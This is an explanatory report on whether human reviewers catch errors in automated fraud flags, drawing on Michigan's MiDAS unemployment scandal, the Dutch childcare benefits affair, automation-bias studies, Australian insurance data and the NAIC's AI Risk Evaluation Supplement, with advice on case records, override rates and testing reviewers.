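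4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted her tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

According to another opinion in the case, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Justia), a fraud finding required an overpayment caused by intentional conduct. MiDAS could not assess intent, so it treated a missed deadline as proof of intent.

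A missed deadline is poor evidence of intent because many people never saw the questionnaire. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes the case of Teddy Broe, who had stopped collecting benefits and no longer used the online account where the agency sent its messages. The agency billed him more than $8,000 but later withdrew the bill. The questionnaire also didn't warn people that failing to reply would count as fraud. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to make the form clearer, but the new version left out both the warning and the facts behind the suspicion.

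Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer said she had resigned, which could have made her ineligible. An examiner opened a fraud case in May 2014, and the software posted a questionnaire on her online account. She didn't answer it, and a year later she owed $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted she had deleted emails from the agency and had not read letters on her account, because she was no longer seeking benefits. Ignoring those messages may have been careless, but it doesn't show whether she lied when she applied.

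### How many findings the agency reversed

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, covers fewer than half of the agency's findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the rate in December 2016. The agency had reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, but it had issued about 53,600 in all (Associated Press, 2017).

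The agency published a fuller count in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). By then it had reviewed all 62,784 unappealed fraud penalty cases from the period.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software started the case, then an investigator took part | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

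The 93% figure is therefore accurate for the first batch, but 85% is the better figure for automatic findings as a whole. If the first batch all belonged to the 40,195 automatic findings, the agency reversed about 74% of the others. The agency's categories are not entirely consistent, though. In May 2017 it counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, but by August it counted only 22,589.

The mismatch was usually real, even in cases that were reversed. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

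The agency's own method caused other mismatches. It often had only an employer's total wages for a quarter, and it spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $900 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Her total wages are $5,400, or about $415 for each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked in every week she claimed benefits.

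This error was common even where staff had been involved. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, covers 14,454 cases with staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of those reversals. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging wages, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Some of the people it cleared may have been working, but the agency could no longer show it.

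In another 15% of the reversals, or about 1,000 cases, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. It made 7.5% of the reversals because of information that arrived after the original decision, and 5% because there had been no overpayment.

The agency was slow to issue refunds. By December 2016 it was returning $5.4 million to 2,571 people, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016), and by the following August the total was more than $20.8 million. Grant Bauserman had protested a $19,910 demand on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, three months before it declared its own findings void. He sued, and in 2022 Michigan's supreme court held that people in his position could seek damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution.

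The state agreed that autumn to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people joined the action, so the average share is roughly $6,250 before legal fees. In the separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors. The four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law.

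### What the comparison between 85% and 44% can show

The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and the two groups probably differed from the start, so the comparison does not show that adding a person halved the error rate. The staff cases also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). A claimant the agency reached was less likely to receive a fraud finding merely for missing a message.

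The figures also leave out everyone whom the staff cleared, because the agency reviewed only people who had received a penalty. They therefore cannot show what share of wrong flags the staff corrected. Suppose investigators received 125 flagged cases, 100 of them honest, and cleared 80 of the honest people but confirmed the other 20 along with the 25 frauds. They would have corrected four out of five wrong flags, yet 44% of their findings would be wrong, which matches the published figure. The share would also be 44% if they had received 45 cases, 20 of them honest, and confirmed them all, correcting no wrong flags.

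Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can repeat the software's errors. According to Lawson's order, staff could make fraud findings with the same logic trees as the software, and those trees required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer the questionnaire. A reviewer who has to apply that rule can't clear an honest claimant who never saw the questionnaire.

Even the records of staff involvement are doubtful. In the file of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, each change of stage is marked "batch", the system's label for an automatic step. The changes happened within several seconds of one another, well outside office hours, but the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the findings. Mendyk's case is also a reason not to assume that every accused person was blameless. She conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly, maintained that it was a mistake,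 and later signed a court settlement admitting fraud.

Reviewers may also have worked from incomplete files. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, of a major fault in importing data into MiDAS. The system often accused people without all the necessary information. An examiner who relied only on the data in MiDAS would have repeated the error.

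Appeals are another check. A February 2016 state audit, summarised in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. But people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so appealed cases are not representative of all flags. People who appeal can also bring new facts to the hearing.

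The Michigan data can't show how many errors human review prevented, but about 9,900 fraud findings passed an investigator and were later overturned on a second review.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a federal settlement made the change binding, as the agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Human decisions did not fix the agency's other problems. Between January 2020 and October 2022 it paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims, some of them from people in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). The pandemic had changed both the number of claims and the rules, so this is not a fair test of human reviewers, but checking too little does harm taxpayers and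 honest claimants.

### Dutch officials who were not told the reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications but got no information about why the model had scored them highly.

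One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who sees only that a file is "high risk" can't discover or object to this. She can only search the file for something wrong. There would often be something to find, because childcare benefit depended on income, hours of care and the parent's own contribution. Under the strict reading of the law that the authority applied for years, a small defect such as a missing signature could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. Parents whom officials classed as having acted with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary payment plan.

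The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. That December, the data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

There is no Dutch equivalent of the 44%, so it is unknown how many wrong flags the officials corrected. It is also unclear how much of the harm began with the model. *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, a 2017 report by the Dutch National Ombudsman, covers 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped because it suspected the childminding agency they used. People raised that suspicion, and the model added a way to select more families, whom officials would then treat under the same harsh rules.

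### From public benefits to private insurance

Both schemes were public, and a state has powers that an insurer lacks, such as taking a tax refund without going to court. An insurer that suspects fraud usually doesn't pay the claim. Its customer may also be able to complain to an ombudsman, and can switch insurers unless a fraud marker stops others from covering her. A Michigan fraud finding required intent, whereas a New York home insurer can rescind a policy over an innocent mistake.

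The way the errors arose applies more readily to insurance. The burst-pipe homeowner's claims record, like an employer's wage report, can be wrong, and even if it is right, she may have answered honestly. An insurer's software could email a request for a receipt to an address she no longer uses and treat her silence as suspicious. If the insurer told its investigators that a mismatch and no reply amount to fraud, they would repeat Michigan's mistakes however carefully they read the file.

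Money may also influence how hard an organisation looks for its own mistakes. Michigan put the penalties and interest it collected into a fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. An insurer likewise keeps the money when it refuses a claim. These incentives are a reason not to rely on the organisation alone to find wrong refusals, though they don't prove bad faith in either case.

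### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is easier to measure in an experiment because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually reliable but missed certain events. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it, even though their other instruments contradicted it.

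Professionals make the same kind of error as a student in a simulator, who has little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, so even they misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions.

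Language models can have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had been trained to use AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Average accuracy was 85% in the group with sound advice and 73% in the group with the errors. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, but a more accurate model would not necessarily remove the problem. If errors are rarer, reviewers get less practice at spotting them and have less reason to look.

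Some experiments find no automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three studies in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants; the last group were civil servants. They found that participants were no more willing to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the 904-person study, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made them more alert to discrimination.

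These results conflict less than they appear to. The radiologists may have followed a colleague's wrong suggestion as readily as a machine's. If so, a claims handler would be as likely to follow an investigator's wrong report as an investigator would be to follow a wrong fraud score.

The most encouraging study examined real decisions by staff who answer calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These staff see a score estimating the risk to the child and decide whether to send someone to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could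 look at the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the other information.

None of these experiments involved insurance investigators. The effect could be larger or smaller in a claims department, and it probably depends on how often the flags are right. A radiologist who has seen ten good suggestions in a row has a reason to trust the eleventh. If only about three flags in ten are right, as in the invented insurer's case, investigators may learn to distrust the software and start approving fraudulent claims.

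### Whether explanations help fraud analysts

An obvious remedy for the Dutch problem is to tell the reviewer why the software flagged the case. Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve criminal investigators at a British agency for *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*. One complained that existing tools produce many false positives. The investigators asked for a summary justifying each output and an indication of when the output is uncertain. One investigator would accept a slower tool if it were more accurate. The interviews show what might make investigators willing to use a system, but not whether they would catch more of its mistakes.

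Feedzai, which makes software for detecting payment fraud, has tested this with professional fraud analysts. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) gave a small group of them real transactions to judge. Sometimes the analysts saw only the transaction data, sometimes the data and the model's score, and sometimes also an explanation of which details had raised or lowered the score. The explanations came from three common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

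The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the data. Showing them the model's score made them faster but less accurate. Explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy, but none of the three methods fully restored it. The score might still be worth having for a company that wants to clear a queue, but it made things worse for customers it wrongly flagged.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They made the experiment more like the analysts' real work and found no evidence that any of the explanations helped. Modest choices in test design can therefore give a vendor a favourable result, so an insurer should try explanations on its own files and staff before relying on them.

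Explanations of this type describe the model. An investigator might see that the age of the policy added 12 points to the score, but she can't check that against anything outside the model. The Feedzai studies did not test reasons she could check, such as the mismatch with the CUE entry, so they don't show that reasons of that kind are useless to a reviewer. The studies were also about card payments, where an analyst decides quickly from data and rarely speaks to the customer.

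### What happens to investigated insurance claims

The best evidence from insurance itself comes from Australia. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, used its legal powers to collect data from five insurers for its report *Roadblocks and roundabouts* (2019). The data cover 1.6 million car insurance claims made between September 2016 and September 2017. The insurers flagged roughly 78,000 claims (4.85%) as suspicious and investigated 17,587 (about 1.1% of all claims).

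| Outcome of the investigated claims | Share | Approximate number | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 71% | 12,500 | The insurer may have suspected fraud but been unable to prove it |
| Withdrawn by the customer | 15% | 2,600 | Some customers may have been fraudsters and others worn down |
| Refused for another reason | 10% | 1,800 | An exclusion may have applied, or fraud may have been harder to prove |
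| Refused for fraud | 4% | 700 | The insurer may have been wrong |

If all the investigated claims had been flagged, the insurers dropped more than three-quarters of their flags before investigating and then paid most of the remaining claims. This suggests that people do correct wrong flags, at least eventually. Even if every withdrawn or refused claim was fraudulent, 71% of the investigations still ended in payment.

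ASIC concluded that insurers should rethink how they choose claims to investigate. This is reasonable, but insurers didn't necessarily choose badly just because they paid a high share of the claims they investigated. Because fraud is rare, even a useful flag will be wrong more often than right, and an investigation that clears an honest customer has worked. The burden on that customer is a more serious concern. ASIC did not report how many flags came from software and how many from staff, so the data can't show which chose better.

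To find out how investigations affect customers, a research company interviewed 27 customers and ran an online forum with another 25. All of them had been investigated and then paid. Many said that they had felt like criminals. One man, Kevin, had six phone interviews of about an hour each. Another, Dan, waited nine months without a car. Some customers had to produce bank statements, criminal record checks and lists of everyone they had phoned. Nearly one in five said that the insurer had settled the claim only after they complained, threatened to complain or sought legal advice. A sample of 52 people can't show how common such treatment was, and the insurers' side of each case is missing.

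Some of the investigators' methods would make it harder to tell an honest customer from a liar. They asked the same question repeatedly, hoping for an inconsistent answer, and suggested that customers had said things they had not said. A tired or frightened person may well contradict herself under this questioning. An investigator who is already convinced that a claim is false can therefore produce evidence that it is, and the flag will then appear correct in the record.

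Customers withdrew 10% of the investigated claims that took less than 30 days, 21% of those that took 31 to 240 days, and 36% of those that took more than 360 days. Delay may not have caused all of the increase, because the more doubtful claims probably took longer. But ASIC was concerned that some customers who withdrew had valid claims, and no one has corrected the flags on those claims.

Human review sometimes corrected the decision on a claim without removing the suspicion about the customer. A customer named Sam had his claim paid, but his insurer then refused to renew his policy. Because he had to disclose that refusal, other insurers either rejected him or quoted prices he couldn't afford.

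These figures are about nine years old, and two of the five insurers had to resubmit their data after ASIC found errors. They predate most of the tools that insurers now use to detect altered images and voices. A newer count might be quite different, but no regulator seems to have published one on the same scale.

### How people err without software

A fair comparison must include the mistakes people make on their own. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a test at an insurance company in which several underwriters priced the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, equivalent to premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 for the same case. For claims adjusters it was 43%. The test measured estimates of money, not findings of dishonesty, but judging whether somebody lied is hardly more exact, so the outcome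 of a fraud review may depend on which investigator gets the file.

Human investigators can also go too far without prompting from a machine. In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the life insurer TAL had breached its duty of utmost good faith in handling a claim. In 2022, ASIC said it had longstanding concerns about insurers that overuse surveillance and searches for undisclosed facts in disability claims. In Michigan, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them in the year to September 2016. By then, staff had been making every fraud finding for a year, but the decisions also included disputes unrelated to fraud.

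Before MiDAS, the agency's staff seem to have found fraud too rarely. CSG advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalty too harsh. Staff may have been letting real fraud go, as CSG evidently thought. But given how many of the later findings did not hold up, they may also have been reluctant because they rightly saw that an overpayment does not necessarily mean the claimant lied.

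Adding a person to a good model can make the result worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where the AI was better than the people, while the combination tended to beat both where the people were better. So if software is better at noticing a reused photograph, an insurer gains little by having someone compare the two pictures again, and more by having them find out things the software can't, such as why the customer sent the photograph.

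### When review is likely to help

Independent evidence seems to help reviewers most in correcting wrong flags. The Allegheny staff had heard the caller themselves, and Michigan reversed about 1,000 findings once somebody managed to speak to the claimant. Neither group needed to understand the software. A reviewer who has only the data that produced the flag can check the arithmetic, but she will find it hard to notice that the quarter behind an employer's total included seven weeks without work. In the burst-pipe homeowner's case, the phone call to her former insurer is probably more useful than an hour spent studying the score.

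It also helps if reviewers think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to encourage this in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. However, participants liked them less, and an insurer's staff will probably find them irritating too.

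In the earlier Feedzai study, analysts were most accurate when they were slowest. An insurer that measures investigators by files closed per day rewards them for skipping the phone call. But a longer investigation isn't always more thorough. Joe, one of the Australian customers, waited while his claims manager was on holiday and hadn't handed over the file, so nobody was reviewing it. ASIC asked insurers to decide every claim within four months and to limit each interview to 90 minutes. Such limits protect customers without reducing the hours an investigator can spend on the evidence.

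A reviewer also needs the authority to disagree without making extra work for herself. CSG recommended that examiners in Michigan review the software's proposed decisions, which was better than what the agency built. Under its proposal, however, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have had to send the case to a manager for approval, while one who agreed could move on. With hundreds of files waiting, that is a strong incentive to agree. The Allegheny staff overcame a similar obstacle, so it doesn't make correction impossible. An insurer could still reverse this rule and require a second approval to confirm a suspicion of fraud.

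Finally, reviewers can't improve unless they learn which of their decisions were wrong, and in fraud work they rarely find out. An investigator hears nothing more after refusing a claim if the customer gives up, or after paying a clever fraudster. Michigan's agency discovered the scale of its errors because a congressman, Sander Levin, pressed it to reopen old cases. ASIC found that insurers had trouble producing timely and accurate data on the claims they had flagged or investigated. To measure its reviewers' errors reliably, an insurer would need someone who doesn't know the original outcomes to recheck a random sample of closed files, including both cleared and refused claims. If the sample contained only refusals, it would have the same gap as the Michigan figures, and the insurer could not tell whether its reviewers had corrected most of the wrong flags or none.

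## How an insurer can show that a person decided

When an insurer refuses a flagged claim, the customer, a state examiner or a judge may want to know who decided. To show that a person did, the insurer needs good records made at the time. Without such records, Uber could not persuade the Amsterdam court that its staff had really decided. In Michigan, the log in Kristen Mendyk's file cast doubt on testimony that an examiner had made the decision.

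### The NAIC's questionnaires

The NAIC has been writing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool), a set of questionnaires that state examiners can use to test such assurances. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to NAIC minutes and drafts (2026), some states added the questions to an examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change the questions.

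States don't have to use the Supplement, and its questions create no new requirements for an insurer's AI programme. But an examiner can use existing legal powers to demand answers. Mondaq expects the Supplement to become the standard framework for regulators' questions about AI, including in states outside the pilot.

Version 5.0, which the NAIC released for comment on 31 August, has four exhibits:

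| Exhibit | What it covers | What an examiner could learn about fraud screening |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each part of the business, with an inventory of models | How many models the insurer uses against fraud, and how risky it considers them |
| B | The insurer's programme for governing AI, as a narrative or a checklist | Whether a person is in the loop, how many cases go through, how staff find errors, and whether the insurer cut jobs when it introduced the system |
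| C | Details of high-risk models | The version, its known limits, how the insurer tested it and when it last did so |
| D | The data behind the models | Whether they use image analysis, voice analysis, location, past losses or criminal convictions |

The question about job cuts is useful because, if an insurer halved its investigation team when it bought a fraud model, an examiner has reason to doubt that the remaining staff have time to challenge the model's results.

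Under version 5.0, a model has "direct consumer impact" if it automates a decision or suggests an answer to the person deciding, but not if it only supplies information. So an insurer could argue that software that shows an investigator two matching receipts has no direct consumer impact, even if the investigator refuses nearly every claim it sends her. The fraud row in Exhibit A would still include the software in the overall count.

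The insurer also sets its own criteria for a high-risk model, but it must report the risk as it would be without controls. It therefore can't rate a fraud model as low-risk merely because a person reviews the flags. However, version 5.0 defines this "inherent risk" as economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting, so it is poorly suited to measuring the harm of falsely accusing a customer.

The NAIC revised the text twice more in the autumn. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that more than 20 trade associations, vendors and consultants commented on version 6.0 before 30 October. The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's national meeting, which took place in Dallas from 14 to 17 November, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). The Legal 500 article is dated 18 November but describes adoption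 as planned, so it doesn't show whether the NAIC adopted the text or changed it first. The working group reports to a parent committee, which was due to meet on the last day of the meeting. An insurer should check the final wording before building its records around version 7.0.

Version 7.0 now lets regulators leave out rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the ground that they already examine such models when insurers file their rates. That reason holds for pricing, but a rule that flags claims made within thirty days of a policy's start is not part of a rate. MiDAS, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people in Michigan, also followed fixed rules. The exclusion is optional, and an examiner looking at fraud screening has good reason not to use it.

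### Authority, competence and design

Version 7.0 adds guidance on "human in the loop" controls, with three things for regulators to consider. The guidance is aimed especially at AI agents, but it applies equally well to fraud scores.

Regulators first ask whether a reviewer can in practice change the machine's result or escalate the case, and whether the insurer's records show reviewers doing so. A job description can show that an investigator is allowed to clear a flag, but not what happens after she clears it. If she clears 60 flagged claims in a month and her manager reinstates 50 of the flags, she has little authority in practice, and an examiner would learn this only from a log that tracks each override through to the final decision.

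Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that an insurer should be able to give an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. This is a useful minimum, because an insurer that can't find one example has a serious problem. But an insurer with thousands of flagged claims can easily find one, and it will choose its best.

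The guidance then covers whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate the AI tool's performance. This takes different skills from investigating claims. An investigator with twenty years' experience may know how water damages a carpet but not how often the model is wrong. She doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics, but she should at least know what data it uses, what it can't detect, and roughly what share of its flags turn out to be right. An examiner could ask her for that share. If she says "nearly all of them" when the true figure is 29%, her training has failed, even if she holds a certificate. Somebody else at the insurer must be able to judge the model as a whole.

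Finally, regulators consider whether the design of the review supports effective oversight, and whether the insurer can use measures such as override and escalation rates to show that it works. The override rate is the share of the machine's flags or recommendations that reviewers reject, and the escalation rate is the share of cases they pass to someone more senior or specialised. Both are simple to calculate but easy to misread. The insurer should record them alongside basic facts such as how many files each reviewer gets in a day, how long she spends on them and whether she sees the score before reading the evidence.

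### From an assurance to a document

Version 7.0 pairs questions with requests for supporting documents throughout the exhibits, so examiners can check what managers tell them. If an insurer reports that trained investigators review every flag, the examiner might ask for the training material, the staffing figures and the override log.

When Imsirovic asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He hears most of this in conversation and has not seen much documentation. AM Best has no official process for collecting such data, so his impression is only a rough guide to what insurers keep. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) advises insurers to prepare evidence of how their controls operate in practice, as well as descriptions of them.

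The working group left examiners to decide, with the help of the NAIC's existing handbooks, when an insurer's answer needs corroboration. It did not adopt the formal frameworks for weighing evidence that several commenters had proposed. Two states could therefore accept quite different proof from the same insurer.

Insurers completing the checklist in version 5.0 give the name and page number of the document that describes each procedure, which shows only that the procedure was written down. An examiner would have to read case files to learn whether staff follow it, and she should pick the files herself. She would learn more from ten files drawn at random from last month's refusals than from ten the insurer chose.

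### A case file for a duplicate receipt

Suppose the burst-pipe homeowner claims £10,000 from a UK insurer: £9,400 for the carpet and laptop, and £600 for the watch. Her application was accurate, and the policy has no excess. The software finds the watch receipt in another person's earlier claim. A good file might look like this, with all names and details invented:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
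| The flag and its reason | Day 1, 14:02. Image check, version 4.2. The watch receipt matches one in a claim to another insurer four years ago. Fraud score 74. Referred to the SIU. |
| What the reviewer saw, and when | Day 3, 10:05. Both receipts, the claim form and the photographs, with the score hidden. Provisional view at 10:38: "Same receipt. She may have bought the watch second-hand. Need the old claim file." Score opened at 10:41. |
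| Independent evidence | Day 5. The other insurer's file names Tom Reed, at the homeowner's former address. He claimed £140 to repair the watch, so it still existed afterwards. Day 8. Reed's old phone number no longer works. |
| The customer's explanation | Day 6, recorded call, 25 minutes. Asked where she got the watch, she named Reed, a former flatmate, before hearing about the match. She paid him cash and he gave her the receipt. Investigator then sent her both receipts. She had nothing to add. |
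| Was her claim for the watch false? | Not shown. The receipt is genuine, and Reed could have sold her the watch. |
| Was she dishonest? | Not shown. Her account fits the old file. |
| Was she trying to get money she was not owed? | Not shown. |
| Has she proved the loss? | Carpet and laptop, yes. Watch, no: no photograph, bank record or witness. |
| Alternative considered | She found Reed's receipt in the flat and never owned the watch. Possible, but nothing supports it over her account. |
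| Decision | Day 9, 15:20. Pay £9,400. Decline £600 for lack of proof. No fraud finding and no fraud marker. Will reconsider if Reed or anyone else confirms the sale. |
| Who decided | Priya Shah, SIU investigator, on the fraud question. Daniel Cole, claims handler, on the payment. Each could decide differently without a manager's approval. |

The handler recorded the decision on dishonesty separately from the decision on proof, so nobody can later read the declined £600 as a finding that she lied. A different handler might have believed her and paid it. An ombudsman could reconsider the refusal because the file gives the reason for it.

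The insurer will need the model's version number if it later discovers that version 4.2 confused similar receipts. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, regulators are also looking at systems' change histories and at whether the company can audit and explain an outcome.

By contrast, a file might contain only a score and a click: "Score 74. Reviewed. Declined. User PSHAH." It opened at 14:02:57 and closed at 14:03:09. This shows that someone using Shah's login pressed a button twelve seconds after the file appeared. It doesn't show that she opened the receipt, knew about the repair claim or considered any explanation except fraud. If the homeowner complains a year later, Shah will probably not remember the case, and the insurer will have to reconstruct her reasons, though she may not have had any.

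A long file doesn't prove that Shah decided either, because a language model could write every entry in the table in seconds, including the provisional view and the alternative, and Shah could approve them all unread. The parts of the file that are hardest to invent come from outside the system, such as the other insurer's reply and the recording of the call. The insurer should also keep the original time of each entry, preserve earlier versions, and mark any text that a model drafted. A provisional view is useful as evidence only if Shah couldn't rewrite it after seeing the score.

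### What an override rate can show

The hypothetical insurer's model flags 2,780 claims, of which 800, or about 29%, are fraudulent. Suppose its reviewers confirm 95% of the flags, or 2,641 claims, as fraud. Even if they catch all 800 frauds, the other 1,841 confirmations must be wrong, and the reviewers would be treating about 93% of the honest customers in the queue as fraudsters.

If reviewers confirm a share *c* of the flags but only a share *r* of the flags are right, they must wrongly confirm at least *c* − *r* of all flags. Here that is 95% minus 29%, or 66%. The true figure is higher if they also clear some of the frauds.

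The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *r* for the files that reach the reviewers. If claims handlers had already removed the weak flags, so that 90% of those remaining were right, a 95% confirmation rate would show only that at least 5% of the flags were wrongly confirmed. "Confirm" also has to mean a finding of fraud, because a reviewer who agrees that 95% of flagged claims deserve a closer look may be right.

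An insurer can mislead itself by counting as fraud every claim its reviewers confirm. It will then conclude that 95% of its flags are right, and the high confirmation rate will look reasonable. To check its reviewers, it needs an estimate of *r* that doesn't come from them.

A very low override rate can therefore be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. A high one is much weaker evidence of careful review, as these three hypothetical teams show:

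| Team | Override rate | Honest customers cleared | Honest customers confirmed as fraudsters | Frauds confirmed | Frauds cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms 95%, at its best | 5% | 139 | 1,841 | 800 | 0 |
| Picks 800 flags at random to confirm | 71% | 1,410 | 570 | 230 | 570 |
| Never makes a mistake | 71% | 1,980 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

The second and third teams have the same override rate. One of them could replace its investigators with dice.

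The override rate also depends on how accurate the flags are. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold raised the number of right flags to 900 and the number of wrong ones to 5,940. A review team that made no mistakes would then override 87% of all flags instead of 71%, and another 3,960 honest people would go through a review. An examiner who treated a high override rate as a sign of careful review would therefore reward the insurer for less accurate flags.

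Escalation rates have a similar weakness. A reviewer may escalate many cases because she takes doubt seriously, or because she wants someone else to be responsible for the decision. It helps to know what the senior person then did, and whether anyone gathered new evidence first.

### Testing the reviewers

An insurer can find out which kind of team it has by putting test files into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. It must know the right answers from something more reliable than its own past suspicion. It could build a file around an invented customer, or adapt an old case in which conclusive evidence turned up later.

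Suppose an insurer plants 40 honest cases with convincing but wrong flags, and the reviewers clear 34, or 85%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 93%. That would rule out routine rubber-stamping but wouldn't distinguish a good team from a fairly good one. The insurer should plant fraudulent cases too, because otherwise a team that clears everything would score 100%.

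If the customer in a test file is invented, a colleague has to play her when the reviewer phones. A simpler test is to leave a vital document out of the file and check whether the reviewer asks for it. The insurer can also give two groups of reviewers the same file, showing one group a fraud score of 30 and the other a score of 90. If the second group finds fraud much more often, the score is influencing the decision more than the evidence is.

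Experienced reviewers may learn to recognise test files and handle them differently from real claims, so the insurer also needs a blind second review of real decisions, including decisions to clear a claim.

Agreement between two reviewers can mislead in the same way as an override rate. If each confirms 95% of flags at random, they will agree on about 90% of files (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Reviewers can also make the same mistake. Two Michigan examiners working from the same averaged wages would probably have reached the same wrong answer. A second review is a better check if the reviewer gets new information, such as from the former insurer's file or another conversation with the customer, in at least a sample of cases.

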